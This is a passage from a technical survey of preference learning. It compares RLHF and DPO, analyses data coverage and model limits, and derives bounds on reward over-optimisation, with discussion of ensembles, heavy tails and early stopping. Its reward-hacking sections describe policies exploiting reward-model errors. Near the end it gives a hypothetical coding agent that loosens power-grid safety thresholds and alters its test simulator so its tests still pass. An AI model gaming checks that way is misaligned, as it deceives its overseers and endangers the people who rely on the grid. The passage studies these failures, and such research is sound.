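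If the policy network can represent the optimal policy for every simple reward, RLHF provably finds the one among these policies that best fits the comparisons. The reward model restricts the search to these policies, which would be hard to do by constraining the policy directly, but it adds no information about the raters.

One function is simpler than the other, even though each determines the other, because a language model has to choose each token before it has written the rest. Suppose an answer about the South African president can open with "As of my last update" or "The president is", and raters care only whether it ends by advising the user to check, which earns a reward of 1. The reference policy gives this advice 90% of the time after the first opening and 10% of the time after the second.

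A reward model only has to recognise the advice. At β = 1, the optimal policy must also multiply the odds of the first opening over the second by

(0.9e + 0.1) / (0.1e + 0.9) ≈ 2.17,

although nobody cares about the opening. In a real response, the corresponding sum runs over every possible continuation at every token. DPO has to learn the results of all these sums from the comparisons, while RLHF can work them out by sampling after it has learned the reward.

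Two experiments test the prediction that online training loses its advantage when judging is no easier than writing. In one, models wrote two-word summaries, which require little planning, and online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a summary's wording appears, in order, in a hidden human-written summary. Judging exactly would require knowing the hidden summary, and a model that knew it could copy it. Offline DPO scored 0.354, online DPO 0.352 and a second pass of offline DPO 0.358.

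Both results fit the explanation, but they could also have other causes. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so the comparisons probably cover the plausible ones much better. With ROUGE-L, the reward model isn't given the text that determines the score, and under almost any account, training with an inaccurate reward model would work poorly.

Swamy and colleagues also found a similar gap, 10–12 points, when they trained on smaller and smaller parts of the dataset. If their explanation is right, the gap should vanish with unlimited data, because the comparisons would then determine the right policy everywhere. They suggest that even the full dataset is far too small for that to happen.

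### What the comparisons leave out

Another explanation is that offline methods such as DPO need much broader data coverage than online methods, as the theorem of Song and colleagues (2024) mentioned earlier shows. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* attributes this to the KL penalty, which offline methods can't apply to the responses the policy generates.

Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains all of it. Adding a KL penalty calculated on fresh samples to DPO narrows the gap without closing it, and some offline methods do well without a reference policy. They also note that their offline and online runs used the same regulariser. This objection is less convincing, because DPO's regulariser acts only on the responses in the training data, which differed between the two runs.

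### How coverage improves from round to round

Coverage can also change during training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of DPO that samples pairs from the current policy in each round, obtains new preference labels, and refits the policy. A better policy produces more informative pairs, which improve the policy further.

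Their policies reweight the reference policy using a weighted sum of features. Let r_k be the distance between the learned weights and the best ones after k rounds, and let C(r) measure how poorly a policy at distance r can cover the best policy's responses, with 1 meaning perfect coverage. With n comparisons per round, their bound has the form

r_(k+1)² = (A/n) · C(r_k),

where A collects the other terms. In the worst case C(r) is e^(2r). Suppose the starting distance is 3 and A/n is 0.005. Coverage is then about 403 at the start, and the distance falls from 3 to 1.42, 0.29, 0.09 and 0.08 over four rounds. If the same formula governed an offline learner, four batches from the starting policy would only reduce the distance to 0.71, and reaching 0.08 would take over 300 batches. The first on-policy batch must be large enough to make progress, though. With A/n at 0.05, the bound after one round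 would be larger than the starting distance.

In general, write C for the coverage at the starting distance R. Ignoring constants and some logarithms, the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best weights is

- C/ε² for an offline learner, in the worst case
- the larger of R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε) for on-policy DPO.

With C = 10,000, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, this gives a million comparisons offline and about 46,000 on-policy. Poor initial coverage still increases the number of comparisons the on-policy learner needs, but the learner no longer has to make up for it again with every gain in precision.

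The theorem's constants are so large that, with 4,096 features, its condition requires more than 40 billion comparisons per round, even with perfect coverage and β = 1/R. The comparison of rates is therefore more useful than the numbers. Kim and colleagues also show that sampling doesn't have to be purely on-policy. If half of each batch comes from a distribution designed in advance to cover every direction in feature space, two rounds are enough, and the number of comparisons needed no longer depends on initial coverage.

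In one experiment, three passes of offline DPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on the length-adjusted version of AlpacaEval 2 from 32.0% to 41.3%. On-policy DPO reached 39.8% after one round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three.

But a separate reward model labelled each new batch in this experiment, and the theorem assumes labels that follow the true preferences, so in both cases the labels add new information in every round. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, the labels came from a reward model fitted to the original comparisons. Better coverage could then bring the policy closer to the responses that reward model scores highly, but it couldn't correct the reward model's mistakes.

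### When one of the models is too limited

The remaining explanation applies even with unlimited data. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) study cases where the reward model can't represent the true reward, the policy can't represent the optimal policy, or both. They score each method by the true reward of the policy it produces, minus the KL penalty.

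| | Policy network is adequate | Policy network is too limited |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model is adequate | RLHF and DPO are equally good | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| Reward model is too limited | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better | Equal if both have the same limits; otherwise either can win |

Their simplest case has three responses. Suppose these are a short correct answer, a long correct answer and a wrong answer of medium length, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The reference policy gives each a third of the time, and the policy has a single parameter, which makes answers longer or shorter. Adjusting it towards short answers multiplies the odds of the short answer over the medium one by some factor, and divides the odds of the long answer over the medium one by the same factor.

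Raters prefer each correct answer to the wrong one 73% of the time and are evenly split between the correct ones. Changing the policy's one adjustable parameter would improve DPO's fit to one comparison but worsen its fit to the others by more, so DPO leaves the parameter unchanged. RLHF with the true reward instead optimizes the policy's overall score. Moving the parameter far in either direction almost eliminates the wrong answer, though it also eliminates one of the correct ones.

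Now suppose the reward model has the dial and the policy is free. The reward model must score the medium answer halfway between the other two, and the best fit gives all three the same score. RLHF then changes nothing, while DPO finds the optimal policy. At β = 0.1, the results are:

| Method | Short, correct | Long, correct | Medium, wrong | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with a limited policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.67 |
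| RLHF with a limited policy | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 0.89 |
| RLHF with a limited reward model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.67 |
| DPO with an unrestricted policy | 50% | 50% | Under 0.1% | 0.96 |

(RLHF with a limited policy could equally well choose the long answer. Either way, training would need a small nudge to begin, because the gradient is exactly zero at the starting policy.)

Shi and colleagues find that fresh samples don't always improve DPO when only the policy is limited. In a similar example with larger rewards, online DPO reaches the same poor policy as offline DPO. But if the reward model and policy share the same limits, online DPO can beat both offline DPO and two-stage training. A limited model can't fit every comparison, and training on fresh samples makes it fit the comparisons that matter for the responses it currently gives.

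It isn't obvious which case describes real systems. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely to be too limited, because it has to represent the sums over continuations described above. The model sizes in InstructGPT might suggest instead that the reward model is the weaker part, since a 6-billion-parameter reward model was used to train a 175-billion-parameter policy.

### Learning a sparse reward

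They also show that the reward model can have an advantage when both networks are adequate. Their example is a two-token response in which the reward for the first token is *sparse*, meaning that it depends on only k of d features. DPO must instead learn the best policy's preference for the first token, which also depends on what the reference policy tends to write next and can therefore involve all d features.

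With n comparisons, the squared error in the reward gaps is, ignoring constants and some logarithms, at most

- (k log d)/n for a reward model that searches every set of k features
- √((k log d)/n) for a practical method that penalises large weights.

Direct fitting has an error of at least order d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons. With 4,096 features and 10,000 comparisons, d/n is 0.41.

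The practical method's bound shrinks more slowly than d/n, so the bound no longer shows an advantage for the reward model above about 400,000 comparisons. The proof also fixes the second token's weights at their true values and chooses a reference policy that keeps DPO from exploiting the sparsity. Still, the example turns Swamy and colleagues' informal idea of a simple judge into a theorem. In experiments with GPT-2 Large, reward models also outperformed DPO's implicit reward when Shi and colleagues cut the training data from 9,000 comparisons to 1,000.

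### Telling the explanations apart

Many policies can fit the comparisons equally well but behave differently elsewhere, so the coverage argument implies that direct fitting leaves much undetermined. The simplicity argument adds a reason why a reward model's scores for unfamiliar responses might be good enough to choose among those policies. Training on fresh samples applies those scores to what the policy actually writes, but if the reward model didn't generalise, this would only pass its errors on to the policy.

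The explanations disagree about what would close the gap:

| Change | If judging is simpler | If coverage is poor | If the policy is too limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many more comparisons of the same kind | Gap shrinks | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Same number of comparisons, spread over all plausible responses | Gap remains | Gap shrinks | Gap remains |
| Larger policy network | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap shrinks |

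An experiment could vary all three separately. For each prompt, researchers could fix a list of several hundred full-length responses and have the policy generate only responses from that list, still token by token. An existing reward model could supply the "true" reward, as in Razin and colleagues' experiments. They could then cover all or only part of the list, change the number of comparisons, and freeze some of the policy's layers to limit what it can represent. Keeping the responses long would avoid the problem with the two-word test, which made writing easier and coverage better at the same time.

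The source of the new labels should vary too. One version of online training would label the fresh samples with a reward model fitted to the original comparisons, and another would label them with the true reward. Any advantage in the first version would have to come from making better use of the original comparisons, while a further gain in the second would measure the value of new preference information.

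## Optimising a reward that is partly wrong

Fresh samples help only if the reward model scores them accurately. A learned reward is a *proxy* for the true one and always contains some error, even when raters judge perfectly. Optimisation shifts the language model towards the responses that the proxy overrates most, so true reward can fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. Researchers call this *over-optimisation* or *reward hacking*.

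### How a rare error becomes a common one

The earlier answer that adds an invented biography has a true reward of −1, but the reward model gives it a score of 3. The reward model correctly scores the Zuma answer 0 and the plain Ramaphosa answer 1. Suppose the reference policy gives the Zuma answer 60% of the time, the plain Ramaphosa answer 39.9%, and the answer with the biography 0.1%.

On the reference policy's own responses, the average error is just 0.004, and the reward model misranks only 0.2% of pairs. But the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by e^(score/β) before rescaling, which favours the biography heavily when β is small:

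| KL weight β | KL divergence | Share of biographies | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.1% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 1.2% | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 3.1% | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 10% | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 4.10 | 65% | 2.29 | −0.32 |
| 0.2 | 6.71 | 98% | 2.96 | −0.96 |

The average error grows from 0.004 to 3.9 although the reward model never changes. True reward peaks at a β of about 0.6 and later falls far below its starting point.

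We can work out when the fall begins. Write r̂ for the proxy reward. As 1/β increases, the true reward of the optimal policy changes at the rate

Cov(r*, r̂),

where the covariance is over the current policy's responses to the prompt. True reward therefore rises only while better responses tend to get higher scores. In the example, the covariance is 0.24 under the reference policy and −0.24 at β = 0.5. Testing the reward model on the reference policy's responses would reveal only the first figure.

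### What a limit on optimisation guarantees

Random noise does less damage. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the expected true gain is then the proxy gain multiplied by

Var(true reward) / [Var(true reward) + Var(noise)].

If true reward and the proxy's error both have variance 1, the highest-scoring of 100 responses is about 3.5 above average on the proxy but only 1.8 above average in true reward. Selecting with a perfect reward model would have given a gain of 2.5. The error reduces the gain, but more optimisation still never lowers true reward.

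Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a bound that doesn't need the errors to be normal or independent of quality. They assume that the errors are *sub-Gaussian* with parameter v, meaning that the average of e^(t × error) is at most e^(t²v/2) for every t. This makes large errors about as rare as they would be under a normal distribution with variance v. If we choose the highest-scoring of N responses, the expected loss in true reward, compared with choosing the best of them, is at most

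2√(2v log N).

The chosen response has the highest sum of true reward and error. Its true reward can therefore be lower than the best response's by at most the difference between their errors. That difference is no larger than the gap between the largest and smallest errors, which the bound limits. With v = 0.25, the bound is 3.0 for 100 responses and 4.3 for 10,000.

A small average error doesn't imply a small v. In the biography example, the variance of the errors is only 0.016, but v must be about 1.16 to allow for the rare error of 4.

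There is a similar bound for a limit on KL divergence. For any function f of the response, a standard inequality gives

E_π[f] ≤ D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E_ref[e^f].

If we set f to t times the error and choose the best t, we find that a policy within K nats of the reference can raise the average error by at most √(2vK). The true gain is therefore at least the proxy gain minus √(2vK), which limits the harm but doesn't ensure an improvement. At β = 0.5 in the example, true reward could fall by up to 0.65 under this bound, but it actually rises by 0.25.

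### Measuring the rise and fall

Because gathering enough human judgements to track true reward throughout training would be expensive, Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of those comparisons, and then optimised policies against the proxies.

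Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gain in true reward closely followed

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-N sampling
- d(a − b log d) for PPO,

where a and b depend on the reward model. True reward first rises roughly in proportion to d, then levels off and falls. Under best-of-N sampling it peaks at d = a/(2b), so halving b doubles both the distance to the peak and the gain there. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The PPO formula probably fails very close to the initial policy, where its slope is infinite.

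Larger reward models had a smaller b. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, though true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

Gao and colleagues suggest that noise mainly reduces a, while b reflects errors on unfamiliar responses, such as rewarding length after it stops helping.

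Adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the true reward. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on the training settings. The experiments leave out human raters' mistakes because another model supplied the labels.

DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the PPO formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4-judged win rates replace true reward. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but didn't prevent over-optimisation.

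### How much gain the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no equally simple formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one by treating alignment as a choice from a list. The true rewards of the possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (not the logistic function here). Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. Developers compare M pairs, chosen without knowing the prompt or the rewards. The initial policy also ignores the rewards, and the trained policy can move at most K nats from it. The expected gain in true reward is then at most

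σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K follows from the inequality above, with f set to a multiple of the true reward instead of the error. The limit from M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. At best, a policy finds the best of those 2pM, and the largest of m independent normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula allows for falling back on an average response. The limit from M holds however developers use the comparisons, and whether or not the labels are noisy.

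More data therefore raises the cap very slowly. If p is 0.01 and K is large, the cap is about 3.3σ with 10,000 comparisons and 4.5σ with a million. Reaching the first cap would take at least 5.3 nats, and reaching the second at least 9.9. A policy limited to 5 nats could reach neither, so the extra data would not raise its cap.

Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset whose gain is within a constant factor of the cap, by comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses. When M and K are very large, the gain is at least about 71% of the cap, but at realistic sizes it can be much further below the cap. With a million comparisons and p = 0.01, only about 14 of the ranked responses suit a typical prompt, and the best of 14 is on average 1.7σ above the mean. Comparing more responses, but not every pair, might do better.

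To test the formula, they treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest true reward that best-of-N sampling reached at any N, and repeated the test with an approximation of the optimal KL-penalised policy.

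A curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 97–99% of the variation in peak reward with noiseless labels, and about 95–96% with labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed about a third of them. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for a curve proportional to √M and 57% for one proportional to M. Using log M without the square root worked almost as well, explaining 99.0%, because the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies when the labels were noiseless.

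There is good evidence that returns diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the theory's explanation. In the theory, a policy gains only by choosing responses that developers have already compared, but all the test responses were new, and a reward model that generalises can help a policy choose among those too. The researchers also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the variety of prompts grew along with the number of comparisons.

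The theorem also explains why gains level off, but not why true reward falls. In the construction, each response's proxy score is its expected true reward given the comparisons, so a response that nobody has compared gets an average score. Proxy and true reward are then equal on average under any policy that relies on these comparisons, so stronger optimisation can't lower expected true reward. Real reward models, however, can give high scores to responses about which the data provide little information, such as the invented biography.

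### When the KL penalty protects

The √(2vK) bound fails when very large errors are too common for any finite v. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than e^(−ct) for every positive c. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it.

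Their construction gives responses with scores above t a total probability of c/t. This raises the average score by roughly c or more, and the KL divergence is about

(c/t) · log(1 / Pr(score > t)).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

For example, suppose errors exceed t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy, for t above 1. Raising the probability of errors above 1,000 to 1% increases the average error by 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of errors above a million to 0.001% gives the same increase, but requires only 0.0003 nats. If the errors were normal with the same standard deviation, this increase would require at least 150 nats. The new policy almost always behaves like the reference policy, so if true reward is light-tailed, it gains almost no true reward despite its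 much higher average proxy reward.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit, then the policy's average true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. The factor e^((r* + error)/β) is the product of e^(r*/β) and e^(error/β). Because the errors are independent of true reward, the second factor cancels when we calculate average true reward, as long as its own average is finite. At any given β, the policy therefore earns exactly the same average true reward as it would with a perfect reward model, but the errors move it further from the reference policy.

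Independence is essential, and it isn't enough for errors to average zero at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true reward has a standard normal distribution. Errors have a standard deviation of 2 when true reward is between −1 and 1, and are zero otherwise. A response with a proxy score above 6 is then more than a million times as likely to be a mediocre one with a lucky error as an excellent one. As the score required rises, average true reward approaches 1. (They give the limit as zero, but among the mediocre responses, those with a true reward near 1 need the least luck.)

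One study tested whether real reward models are heavy-tailed, using one based on Pythia 1.4B and another called Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia model's scores for random token sequences were approximately normally distributed, and so were Starling's scores for text generated by a Llama chat model. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were heavy-tailed. The study also searched for token sequences that Starling would score unusually highly. Using the best of these 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original model, so it was not a threat.

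The proxy reward's light tails suggest that its errors are light-tailed too, but Gao and colleagues still saw true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because real errors depend on true reward. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works.

Later work partly supports the finding about tails. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They had to transform the scores artificially to create heavy tails, after which training with a KL penalty made true reward rise and then collapse. (A stronger reward model stood in for the truth.)

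In another experiment, they trained a policy to attack a reward model directly through token sequences, a method that can produce nonsense with very high scores. The upper tail of the scores became heavier than a normal distribution's. This is weaker evidence of heavy tails in Kwa and colleagues' sense, because a tail can be heavier than normal and still fall exponentially. The theorem also concerns scores under the reference policy, not under a policy trained to attack the reward model.

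Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the KL divergence with a *Rényi divergence*, which penalises large increases in a response's probability more heavily. With a Rényi divergence of order 2, the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by how far its score exceeds a threshold, and gives responses below the threshold zero probability.

In the biography example, a policy with a threshold of zero produces the biography 0.7% of the time and earns a true reward of 0.99. The usual KL-penalised policy, at the same KL divergence of 0.92, produces it 14% of the time and earns 0.60. But a looser limit would allow a threshold of 1, and the policy would then produce only the biography. Their theorem limits how far the proxy reward can rise, so it doesn't guarantee any gain in true reward.

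### Pessimism, ensembles and stopping early

Pessimism, described earlier, would give the biography a low score. It has the strongest guarantee of the common remedies, but that guarantee holds only under realisability, the assumption that some candidate reward is correct. Liu and colleagues describe reward hacking as a problem of decision-making under misspecification, where this assumption fails. If no candidate reward can distinguish invented facts from real ones, they may all give the biography a high score, and pessimism won't help.

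An *ensemble* estimates uncertainty by training several reward models and comparing or averaging their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this remedy in Gao and colleagues' set-up. Afrin and Shihab show what limits it. If J reward models have errors with variance s² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

s² · [1/J + (1 − 1/J)ρ].

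With a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6s², and adding more can't reduce it below 0.5s². Under normal errors, v falls in the same proportion, so the earlier bound on lost reward shrinks by at most 29%. In one test of real reward models, a panel of four was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models.

Disagreement between the models doesn't reveal the errors they share. If all five have learned to reward length, they may all give the biography a 3. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone cannot identify a shared error, because adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores the same. Developers need outside evidence, such as a fact-check, to identify these errors.

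They also tested five reward models on mathematics problems, with 32 candidate answers to each. Averaging the five scores selected a correct answer for 10% of 120 test problems, about three percentage points above the individual models' average. At least one candidate was correct for 37% of the problems, so averaging missed most of the possible gain. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat averaging. The small model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so these results may not apply to stronger models.

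Developers can stop early without estimating uncertainty, but they have to know when to stop. By the covariance rule above, a little optimisation helps whenever the reference policy's better responses tend to get higher scores. The best time to stop is when this is no longer true of the current policy's responses. Developers can't tell from the proxy reward when that happens, so they would have to keep collecting human judgements during training.

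Aouad and colleagues suggest increasing the KL limit in line with log(pM), which would allow about 2.3 more nats for every tenfold increase in comparisons. This rule doesn't give a starting limit, because nobody knows p for real data.

New judgements can also improve the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add b·d·log k to the final true reward. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round add up to d. It also implies that retraining does not reduce the losses from noise, which lower a.

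### Agents with many possible outcomes

A partly wrong reward can do more harm when an agent acts in the world. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes improve its score but increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

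The designer could forbid these two actions, but there may be too many other ways to exploit the reward to list in advance. Marklund and colleagues calculate how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain if a highly capable agent is to optimise it safely. Under their assumptions, the number of bits is at least

(1/q) · D_KL(V_safe ‖ V_0),

where the divergence, also in bits, is between two yes-or-no distributions. V_safe is the lowest average true reward that counts as safe. V_0 is the average from optimising a reward function chosen without any information about what the designer wants, plus half the standard deviation. The probability q is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that the agent can bring about any particular outcome.

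If V_safe is 0.5 and V_0 is 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If q is one in a billion, the proxy must contain at least 4 billion bits. A comparison provides at most one bit, so developers would need at least 4 billion comparisons. The factor 1/q is so large because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible and has to identify enough safe ones to cover every situation.

This result assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about another. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping outcomes that have the same reward. They argue that the bound stays large because similar outcomes are likely to be possible in the same environments. That seems plausible for narrow groups but not for broad ones, such as all outcomes in which the agent leaves the safety thresholds alone, which it can nearly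 always do. If some group of outcomes is achievable half the time, the bound in the example falls from 4 billion bits to 8 bits. The danger therefore depends largely on whether designers can describe safe behaviour in general terms that the reward model learns correctly.

The theorem also assumes unlimited optimisation. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with a KL penalty, even a proxy containing very little information can improve on the best policy chosen without any information, provided some of those uninformed policies are better than others. They show only that a suitable proxy and penalty exist, so a particular learned reward may not give this improvement. They also suggest updating the reward while the agent works, for instance by letting the agent ask the designer about outcomes it is unsure of. Their theorems don't cover such updates, because they assume the reward is fixed before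 the agent learns about its environment.
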